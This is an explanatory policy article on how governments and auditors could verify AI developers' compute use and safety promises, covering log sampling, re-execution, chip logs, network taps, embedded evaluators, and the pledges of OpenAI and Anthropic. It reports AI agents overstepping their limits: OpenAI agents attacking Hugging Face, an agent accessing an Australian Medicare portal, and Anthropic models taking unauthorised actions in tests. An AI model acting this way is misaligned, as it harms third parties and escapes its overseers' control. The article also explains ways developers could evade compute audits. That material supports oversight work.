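Records also differ in how much computing they represent. A customer's question might take a second of computing and a training run millions of GPU-hours, yet each could be one line in the log. If a single false line among a million conceals a large training run, 299 checks of lines chosen with equal probability have about a 0.03% chance of finding it. Auditors can solve this by sampling GPU-hours instead of lines, so that a job with 1% of the computing has a 1% chance of being picked on each draw. Dean and Larsen's sample of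 30 projects works this way. If projects with false labels used 10% of the computing in the non-capabilities category, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The chance would fall to 26% if they used 1%.

Statistics cannot determine how much uncertainty a government should accept. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty was acceptable.

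### Jobs missing from the log

In the formula, *f* is the share of records in the log that are false. A job that nobody logged cannot come up in the sample. The developer that declares 20,000 chips and trains an oversized model on 30,000 others that it rents abroad could still keep a fully accurate log of its declared cluster. In that case *f* would be zero, and the auditor would find nothing wrong whether it checked 299 records or all of them.

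Lifland says auditors must check both that the computing they can see matches the declared allocation and that there is no computing they cannot see. The first check is for correctness and the second is for completeness. Randomly sampling the log helps only with correctness.

An auditor can use simple arithmetic to detect jobs missing from the logs of known computers. Over two weeks, 20,000 chips supply 6.72 million GPU-hours, and each hour should appear in the log, either under a job or as idle time. If the entries add up to only 6.4 million, the auditor can ask about the other 320,000 hours, roughly what 950 chips would supply in two weeks.

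A company could make the total add up by recording the missing hours as idle, so idle time needs checking too. In Dean and Larsen's example, idle time is 7% of the total, or 1,400 chips in this cluster. At 40% utilisation, those chips would pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in about seven months. Racks that are switched off draw almost no electricity, so separate power meters could confirm much of the reported idle time.

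A restricted job may also appear in the records as several smaller or different ones. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring" and develop a way for cloud providers to detect it from what they can realistically observe about their customers' jobs. They conclude that detection is probably feasible. Their method needs the provider's records, so it offers less protection where a developer runs its own data centres.

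None of this arithmetic helps with chips missing from the inventory, which inspectors have to find by the methods for locating undeclared sites.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An auditor can test whether a selected record is true by running part of the job again. This is stricter than checking that the description, the code and the GPU-hours are consistent with one another, because the same person could have invented all three.

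While a model is training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters at that moment. For each checkpoint, it also computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if the file changes even slightly. By handing over the hashes as training proceeds, the developer commits itself to a history of the run without revealing the model.

Later the inspector randomly picks a stretch of training between two checkpoints. The developer supplies the first checkpoint, the code and the data, and the inspector checks that they match the hashes. The inspector then repeats that stretch on a computer that both sides trust and compares the result with the second checkpoint. The two will rarely be identical, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspector has to accept small differences,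 but not differences so large that a different job would pass.

An inspector could repeat a sample of a training run at modest cost. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train. Repeating 299 of 10,000 equal stretches of that run would take about 83,000 GPU-hours, or 3% of the original, and would cost about $167,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

Rerunning part of the logged work also checks the time the developer declared for it. If the log lists 280 GPU-hours for that part and the inspector completes it in 140 on the same kind of chip, the developer has to explain how the other 140 GPU-hours were used.

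Researchers have tried parts of this on a small scale. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tested ways of confirming which data had produced a model, and caught every type of forgery then known in the research literature. The tests used language models far smaller than the ones governments worry about. Tests on small models give little information about numerical differences across tens of thousands of chips, or about how long a developer would take to assemble old code and data for an inspector. Re-execution also starts from jobs the developer has declared.

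### Logs written by the chips

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed getting around that limitation by having each chip keep its own log, separate from the developer's database. The chip's firmware, the basic software built into it, would occasionally record the time and a hash of the model parameters in memory.

An inspector would select chips at random and read the hashes in these logs. For each hash, the developer would have to produce a declared model that matches it and the training records showing how the model reached that state. The inspector would then re-run a sample of the training to check those records. If the developer had left a job out of its database, it would be unable to account for that job's hash on the chip.

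The same formula gives the number of chips to inspect. If a secret run occupied 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in the run. Each chip must also have recorded at least one hash during the run, so the firmware has to record hashes often enough to catch short jobs.

The inspector would not need to see most of the developer's models, because a hash reveals almost nothing about the file it was computed from. The developer would have to show the inspector its records only for the sampled chips.

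Shavit's proposed scheme depends on trustworthy firmware, but a chip's owner has the motive and the time to tamper with the firmware. The scheme also depends on knowing who owns the chips, so Shavit included monitoring of the supply chain from the factory onwards.

### Network taps

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another design, which requires no trust in the developer's chips. Taps copy the data passing between computers in a data centre. Large training runs produce a lot of this traffic.

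The design separates collecting the evidence from examining it. A simple device at the tap would compute hashes of the traffic as it passed, so the company could not change its account afterwards. If the inspector later asked about a particular hour, the company would have to produce data that matched the hashes and show which job had generated it.

To check a declared job, powerful computers with no connection to the outside world would re-run it and compare the results with the recorded traffic. A much simpler device would control what information left the room, so that in principle the inspector would learn only whether the two matched. Keeping the security-critical devices simple makes it easier for both sides to examine them for hidden functions.

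The design also includes a fallback, zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to prove that it had trained a model within an agreed limit while keeping the model secret. The technique would have to mature before anyone could rely on it for this.

Network taps are ordinary commercial equipment, but the system for checking AI work with them exists only as a design. Its coverage would depend on where the taps are. A tap outside a server may pick up no traffic from a job that runs entirely on that server. This limitation matters little for the largest training runs and more for small experiments.

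Secrecy would also remain a problem. *Proving the Negative* argues that each gain in assurance may expose valuable information, while limiting the exposure leaves more doubt. Better analysis makes this worse, because a method that finds more evidence of cheating in network traffic may also reveal more about how a rival trains its models.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

Inspectors who use logs and taps find a violation after it has happened. Hardware-enabled guarantees could prevent violations by building the rules into the chip or the equipment around it.

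The mildest form of checking is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. Nvidia's H100 already has a "confidential computing" mode that works this way. It lets a customer confirm that the chip is genuine and keeps the customer's data hidden from the data centre's owner.

An arms-control inspector would need more protection than an ordinary customer, because the chip's owner might be a state with a laboratory and months to work on it. In October 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and use them to undermine Nvidia's protection too. The network-tap design therefore does not rely on signing keys or tamper-evident seals as the only defence.

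*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version, which adds a second processor beside the AI chip. This processor would monitor the chip's activity and check that it follows agreed rules, and an enclosure would protect both from tampering. It could, for example, stop a training run at an agreed size unless the developer had a licence to continue. Governments could change the rules later without replacing the hardware, but they would have to agree on who controls the updates, because whoever does could shut down other people's computers.

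The simplest guarantee is a chip that cannot train large models efficiently. For *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Nautilus interviewed two of the more than two dozen researchers who proposed this approach in October 2026. For perhaps ten years, factories would stop making chips suitable for training and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but lack some of the operations needed to train new ones. An inspector could then rule out a large training run in a building by confirming that the chips inside were inference-only.

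That would be far easier than classifying millions of jobs, but the millions of training-capable chips already in data centres would keep working, so for years inspectors would still have to count them and check their use. The proposal would also stop frontier-scale training for any purpose, whereas VCAD would let some continue.

### Six layers

All these methods can fail, so it makes sense to use several with different weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six layers for checking AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, of which three are technical and three depend on people.

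| Layer | What it could reveal | Could it reveal an undeclared site? | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which software a chip ran | No | Partly exists; weak against an owner with physical access |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared jobs | Only if the site exchanges data with a monitored one | Taps exist; the verification system is a proposal |
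| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Whether physical activity matches the log | No | Sensors exist; this use needs testing at scale |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret jobs or false records | Yes | Exist in many industries |
| Interviews with staff | Gaps and contradictions in the company's account | Yes | Inspectors already use them in nuclear verification |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret sites, purchases and orders | Yes | Exists; its reach is secret |

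If the six layers were independent and each had only an even chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64, or 1.6% of the time. But independence is a strong assumption, and it doesn't hold for an undeclared building. No one would have installed sensors or taps there, so all the technical layers would fail together. The three human layers alone would miss the violation one time in eight.

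The technical layers can still make the human ones more effective. If power readings contradict a log, inspectors know which engineers to interview. If an employee reports a secret experiment, inspectors can look for traces of it on particular chips instead of sampling at random. Baker and colleagues caution that much of the technology is unbuilt or has not been tested against determined attackers, and that states would need safeguards to stop anyone abusing such a powerful monitoring system.

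In December 2026 an inspector could combine company logs, random checks, electricity readings and interviews without waiting for new hardware. The inspector could also use re-execution to check selected jobs if developers kept suitable records. The stronger chip logs and the full network-tap system would take more development, and Baker and colleagues' report gives no reason to assume they would work the first time.

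### Safety work or capabilities work?

Even a complete record of what a job did would not settle whether it counts as safety research or capabilities work. Suppose a developer with 20,000 chips may use at most 15% of them, or 3,000, for capabilities work. It declares 2,900 and uses another 800 to train a model to follow instructions more reliably. The developer labels this training safety research because an unreliable model can do harm, but customers will also pay more for a reliable model. If those 800 chips count as capabilities work, the total is 3,700, or 18.5%, and the developer has exceeded the cap without falsifying any records.

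Dean and Larsen would count them, because they define capabilities work as anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to relabel capabilities research as safety research, but it penalises safety projects that also improve capabilities. The developer in the example could keep its reliability project only by cutting other capabilities work, and might well drop the project instead. A narrower definition would remove that incentive, but the developer could then move a great deal of product research into the safety budget.

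The field's history suggests that such cases will be common. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce better-rated ones, partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. It then became a standard method for making chatbots useful. A reviewer of the early experiments could reasonably have chosen either label.

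Dean and Larsen admit that it is hard to give a precise definition. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot make large gains in capability from work it has labelled as something else. Someone still has to judge how large a gain is, often before the experiment has finished.

Under VCAD, the company would label its own jobs, and the auditor would then decide whether to accept the labels. Mowshowitz has asked who audits risk reports and who decides whether they are good enough, and the same questions apply here. An auditor whom the company pays and can replace has a reason to accept doubtful labels. A regulator would be more independent but would need staff who understand the experiments. IFP's pacing plan would raise a similar problem, since officials would have to decide which automated research was risky.

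Auditors could at least measure the disagreement. Two reviewers could independently label the same random sample of projects, and the company could publish how often they differed, weighted by GPU-hours. If they disagreed about projects that used 10% of the compute, nobody could claim to know the capabilities share to within 6%. The auditor could also report the share twice, first counting none of the doubtful projects as capabilities work and then counting all of them. For the developer in the example, the range would be 14.5% to 18.5%, and the public could see that its compliance depended on how those projects were labeled.

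Some work is hard to label because auditors have no transcript of it, for example under a zero-data-retention agreement. They may then be unable to tell an ordinary customer from one doing research whose results will go back to the developer. Lifland also points out that a company could use other developers' models for its own research, so auditors would have to check what it buys from others as well as what runs on its own chips.

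Executives at two leading developers have since suggested limits that would avoid these labels. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather not cap computing power, and would instead block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

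Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would help but warn that developers could distort the measure, so auditors would have to read the training code and inspect the data. Such limits apply to models that auditors know about. Lifland argues that even under a simple rule requiring approval before a training run, someone must check that developers aren't training on unmonitored chips, so a government that chose this rule would still need most of the same records.

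## Checking promises: evaluators, auditors and insiders

When a developer promises to put more computing into safety, give outside evaluators access or delay a model, officials have little they can measure. They have to rely on people who can read internal plans, question staff and say publicly if the company breaks its promise. Including a number does not necessarily make a promise easier to check, as OpenAI showed in 2023.

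### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

Less than a year later, both the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike said the company had not kept its commitment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In May 2024 Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed the figure that summer, but for safety work in general. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models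 early with the government improve AI* points out that the original pledge was to the team whose leaders had left.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked whether it was keeping its promise to the team. OpenAI had not published how much computing it had secured, and "secured" could include capacity that suppliers had agreed to deliver years later. Fortune's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment. In the last case, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years and still claimed to be on track. The records of what the team used were in OpenAI's own systems.

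The pledge also covered 20% of a fixed amount of compute, while OpenAI's total grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. If "secured" meant roughly the first figure, the pledge was for about 40 megawatts, or only 2% of what the company had at the end of 2025, though many readers in 2023 probably took it to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computers.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had moved 5–10% of its compute to safety work. That is a smaller share than the 20% it promised earlier, but 5–10% of 1.9 gigawatts is 95 to 190 megawatts, at least twice the 40 megawatts calculated above. The comparison is uncertain because the new percentage could refer to all of OpenAI's compute or only to research compute, and safety work is a broader category than one team's experiments. An auditor would need a log of jobs, like the one VCAD requires, to determine which promise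 provided more compute for safety.

OpenAI could have made the 2023 pledge checkable by stating a number of GPU-hours, a date for each instalment, and whose jobs would count toward it. An auditor could then have compared the team's usage with the schedule after the first few months.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

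Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model in use.

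*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that evaluators assess developers continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear route for escalating concerns. The assessments would begin with how a developer monitors its AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

Compute is not on that list, but Apollo's method would suit it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. Evaluators who can see every cluster could test the claim "We started no training run above 10^26 FLOP between 1 November and 1 January", but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test.

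### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR and Transluce, nonprofit research groups that test AI models; Goodfire, which develops tools for studying what happens inside these models; and Apollo Research.

| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
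| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | One run; the scope of a second assessment is still open |
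| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four will examine how much compute OpenAI has or how the company divides it. METR comes closest, because the records of a large run could also show its size. But METR would examine a run that OpenAI had identified as its largest, and those records could not rule out a larger one.

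The terms are more open than those of a summer trial. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the flaws they found.

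Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its new terms. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and may read the models' raw chains of thought, the intermediate text a model writes while working on a problem. OpenAI approves each team member, decides whether to grant any further access, and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined.

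The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that Transluce cannot settle with the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, cites court testimony by committee member Zico Kolter that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. The group found this encouraging but noted that the public has few details of when and why the committee acted.

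Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted by newsletter writer Mowshowitz, OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also cannot publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms that it is true, which is called attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

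Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI left a large training run off the list of models it offered for review. Apollo would look for the run's records, but it might not be able to see them because its access covers only agreed models and periods. It would then have to ask OpenAI to attest to the omission. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that it had declined to confirm something, but they might not learn what it was.

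The rule has a purpose, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a false claim from an insider would look authoritative. But it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that could reveal what its documents leave out.

### Less than an employee sees

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing".

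Apollo may speak freely only with employees on a list that OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because providing it would be technically difficult.

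Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company under investigation should not make the final decision about what investigators see, or set different terms for each of them. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list and can obtain official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Companies also worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to an earlier Reuters report.

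These are reasons for starting cautiously, but they don't answer the charge that OpenAI promised more than it has delivered. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, says that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They would therefore not check whether OpenAI had kept a promise about compute.

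### Government testers and the White House Accord

Government evaluators have a different kind of access. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements, as quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*, would give the institute "major new models from each company prior to and following their public release". Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. According to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, they reportedly agreed to supply models with reduced or disabled safeguards, to let CAISI test what a model can do before the developer trains it to refuse.

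CAISI can use this access to contradict a company that says its model cannot help with a cyberattack. It would learn much less about the company's computers, because a model contains no record of how many chips trained it or what else those chips have run. The 2024 wording also refers to public release, so the testers might never see a model that a developer meant to keep for internal use.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute as voluntary. A company that wanted to hide something could decline to renew its agreement, but its absence would be noticeable now that five large developers have signed.

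The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit notes that nobody can enforce it in court.

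ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord. But the four assessors will mostly test models and the company's methods for testing them. Auditors usually check whether a company follows the controls it claims to have, and Mowshowitz finds this check missing from the four agreements. The Accord's auditor can verify claims about compute only if the company and the auditor include compute in the audit's scope.

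### Who pays the examiner

The investigation into the Hugging Face attack needed OpenAI's help as well as its permission. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood conducted it. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for six days in total. There was far too much material to read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers.

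Those agents ran on a model from the same family as the ones that carried out the attack. Stan reports that the agents used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. That is about what OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute every 23 minutes in 2025, but it would be a serious expense for a nonprofit. Without the credits, the investigators might have had to examine much less of the record.

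The company can limit how thorough an inquiry is by choosing how many credits to give. This is a more likely problem than METR softening its findings, and taking the credits does not show that it did. An investigator who expects to need more access next year may also hesitate to publish something embarrassing. Using one model to examine a closely related one adds a technical risk, since both might miss the same problems.

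Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's assessment to contract work for OpenAI.

Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to public standards, and in the United States an independent board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. No comparable body yet oversees the people who assess AI developers, although California's SB 813 would require a state agency to certify some of these assessors. Stan points to Europe, which appointed 60 independent experts in June, as another model. Governments could also charge developers a fee and let a regulator choose and pay the examiners, so that an examiner would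 not lose its next contract for writing a harsh report.

### The Medicare portal

A company can also break an assurance by disclosing something late. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other developers made a series of further admissions, including one about a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had gained access to the portal, and it told the Australian government on 10 September.

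The delay was therefore between ten and forty days. Even ten days is longer than the 72 hours that New York's RAISE Act will allow. A company that needs time to establish what happened can send a short warning first and the details later.

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems and published the news on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's account could therefore be checked against an outsider's. In the Australian case, the disclosure came from the company itself. To verify when it learned of the access, an investigator would need its internal records of the first alert, the messages that followed and when somebody senior read them.

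A court can demand such records. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest that allegation. But if the case goes ahead, lawyers could compare the dates in OpenAI's files with what it told officials, a check that no embedded assessor can insist on.

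### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. In his essay, summarised in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before training a more capable model. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 others were following.

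Anthropic had paused some training before. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's statement in late August that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. The public learned of both pauses from Anthropic.

A checker would first need evidence that the run was due to start in November. A dated plan written before the decision to delay would help, as would a reservation of chips for that month. If the cluster was not going to be ready until January, Anthropic gave up nothing by waiting. There is no sign that this happened, but the company had warned investors that its suppliers might deliver capacity late, so it is reasonable to check.

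The checker would then need a complete record of large jobs from November to January, on rented clusters as well as Anthropic's own. Pre-training a flagship model keeps many chips working together for weeks, so it is hard to mistake for customer traffic. Smaller jobs are easier to mistake for it, and Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research would continue and make up for some of the lost time.

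Even a small share of a large developer's computing can exceed a legal threshold. OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If Anthropic gets as much computing from each watt as OpenAI does, that would be about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of them, running for six weeks at 40% utilisation, could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold. Anthropic could therefore run experiments large enough to produce models that count as having systemic risk and still honour the delay, unless it states how large an experiment may be.

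Checking could continue after the delay ended. Once pre-training began in January, an evaluator could record the hash of the model's random starting parameters and re-run the first part of training from those parameters. Some weeks later, the evaluator could compare the model's progress with the most training the declared chips could have done since January. If the model were further along than that, Anthropic would have to explain the head start.

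Several kinds of evidence that are easier to get, including the computing bill, would prove little. A release could be late for many reasons, or early because of better algorithms. Staff transfers would show that the company had changed its priorities, but a training run can go ahead even after a hundred engineers move to new teams.

The announcement has some indirect support. If this is the delay Anthropic mentioned in its prospectus, a false statement could expose the company to lawsuits from its new shareholders. Its employees would also know whether the run had started, and many of them would have to stay silent for a lie to last.

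Only the first part of the promise, the six-week delay, has clear terms. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January, but Anthropic will decide what counts as satisfactory. An outsider could show that the company had not waited six weeks, but it would be much harder to show that it should have waited longer.

### What Amodei wants Congress to require

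Amodei argued in the same essay that voluntary measures are not enough and proposed five principles for a federal law. The first would require developers to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it, and to report serious incidents publicly. Under the second, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a regulator could block a release.

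The third principle would make embedded evaluators a legal requirement, with access like an employee's. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's staff to check whether it follows the rules. That sets a high standard, because bank examiners don't need the bank's consent to open a file. The US agency that supervises national banks also pays its examiners from fees it charges those banks. A similar arrangement for AI would avoid the problem of evaluators relying on a developer's credits.

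The remaining two principles concern speed. One would limit how far AI systems can build their own successors without people, and the other would slow the most powerful models. Amodei suggests barring developers, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a much more powerful new model to improve later ones, with narrow exceptions for safety work. A regulator could extend this period.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model, it will not use that model for research aimed at greater capabilities. An auditor could check this from a log showing who used the model and for what, although there would be the usual disagreements about which work counts as safety and which as capabilities.

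Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he says obeying it should not protect a company from liability for harm. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points but doubts that tests and audits will have much effect unless the law sets consequences for models that fail them.

Others suspect Anthropic of writing rules that suit it. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which a firm shapes regulation to hold back its competitors. The suspicion grew in October 2026, when somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting and one of its lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture normally happens slowly and out of public view, while the argument over AI is public. Either way, it would be odd for Anthropic to support a rule that let outsiders inspect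 its own records if it had a breach to hide.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They want flexible limits on how far AI can surpass people, and would require a developer to show that it can manage the risks of one level before moving to the next. According to UA.News, they don't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They promised to publish their models' perplexity regularly, and OpenAI has released data on how perplexity has changed over time. Anyone can see whether OpenAI publishes the figures, but checking them would require access to the models and the test data.

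### What employees can add

An outside evaluator works from a list of models, clusters or documents that the company supplies, and an employee may know what is missing from it. For example, without Leike's statement and Fortune's sources, the public would have had no reason to think OpenAI was falling short of its 20% pledge.

His position also limited what he could show. The head of a research team knows which of its requests for chips the company refused, but he may not know how much computing power the company has secured. He can then say that his team was short, but not prove that it received less than 20% of the total. Someone in the finance or infrastructure department would know the total but might not know what the team had asked for, so an investigator would want to speak to both.

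OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, later wrote that in his last week at the company he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in their access. Altman had already promised employee-like access. Balesni wrote that he had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and that nobody had a good answer.

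Balesni's account has weaknesses. He had lost his job and might resent the company, the negotiations he saw could still have ended differently, and he produced no documents. But part of what he said can be checked, and the terms Transluce later published support it. His account doesn't cover compute, and it cannot show that OpenAI was hiding anything in particular. All three researchers say the new arrangements would make hiding things easy.

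The firings may discourage others, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for them. Until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements with departing staff required them to stay silent and allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted. Altman said the company had removed those clauses so that employees could feel comfortable raising concerns. But if an employee who is not on the approved list now approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI into any substantive conversation.

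Employees can go to a regulator instead. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the Act, but it protects only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who pays for chips through a foreign subsidiary would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of lawbreaking, and breaking a voluntary promise is often legal. If someone in OpenAI's finance department had revealed in 2024 how much compute the superalignment team was getting, neither law would clearly have protected them.

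Anthropic's stock market listing gives its staff another way to report a false assurance. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases that began with their information. An employee who knew the six-week delay was false could argue that Anthropic had misled its investors, and report this anonymously through a lawyer.

A tip is most useful when it shows an investigator where to look. If an engineer reports that a large run began on a particular cluster in December, an inspector can ask for that cluster's job records and electricity readings for the month. An insider may be right or badly wrong, as governments have found with defectors from weapons programmes. If no engineer comes forward, there may have been no run, or the few people who knew about it may have had too much to lose.

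## Secret arms budgets: how the money was hidden and how it came out

Governments have also hidden large sums, mostly to pay for weapons. Historians can now read many of the files and compare what a government spent with what outsiders could have noticed at the time. Some governments tried to hide the money from a foreign rival and others from their own legislature, and several kept it from one but not the other.

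### Germany's Mefo bills

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles tightly restricted Germany's armed forces. When Hitler's government began to rearm, it needed to pay manufacturers without the cost appearing in its budget. Hjalmar Schacht, president of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, arranged this in 1934 through a company called Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft ("metallurgical research company"), or Mefo, which did no research and made nothing.

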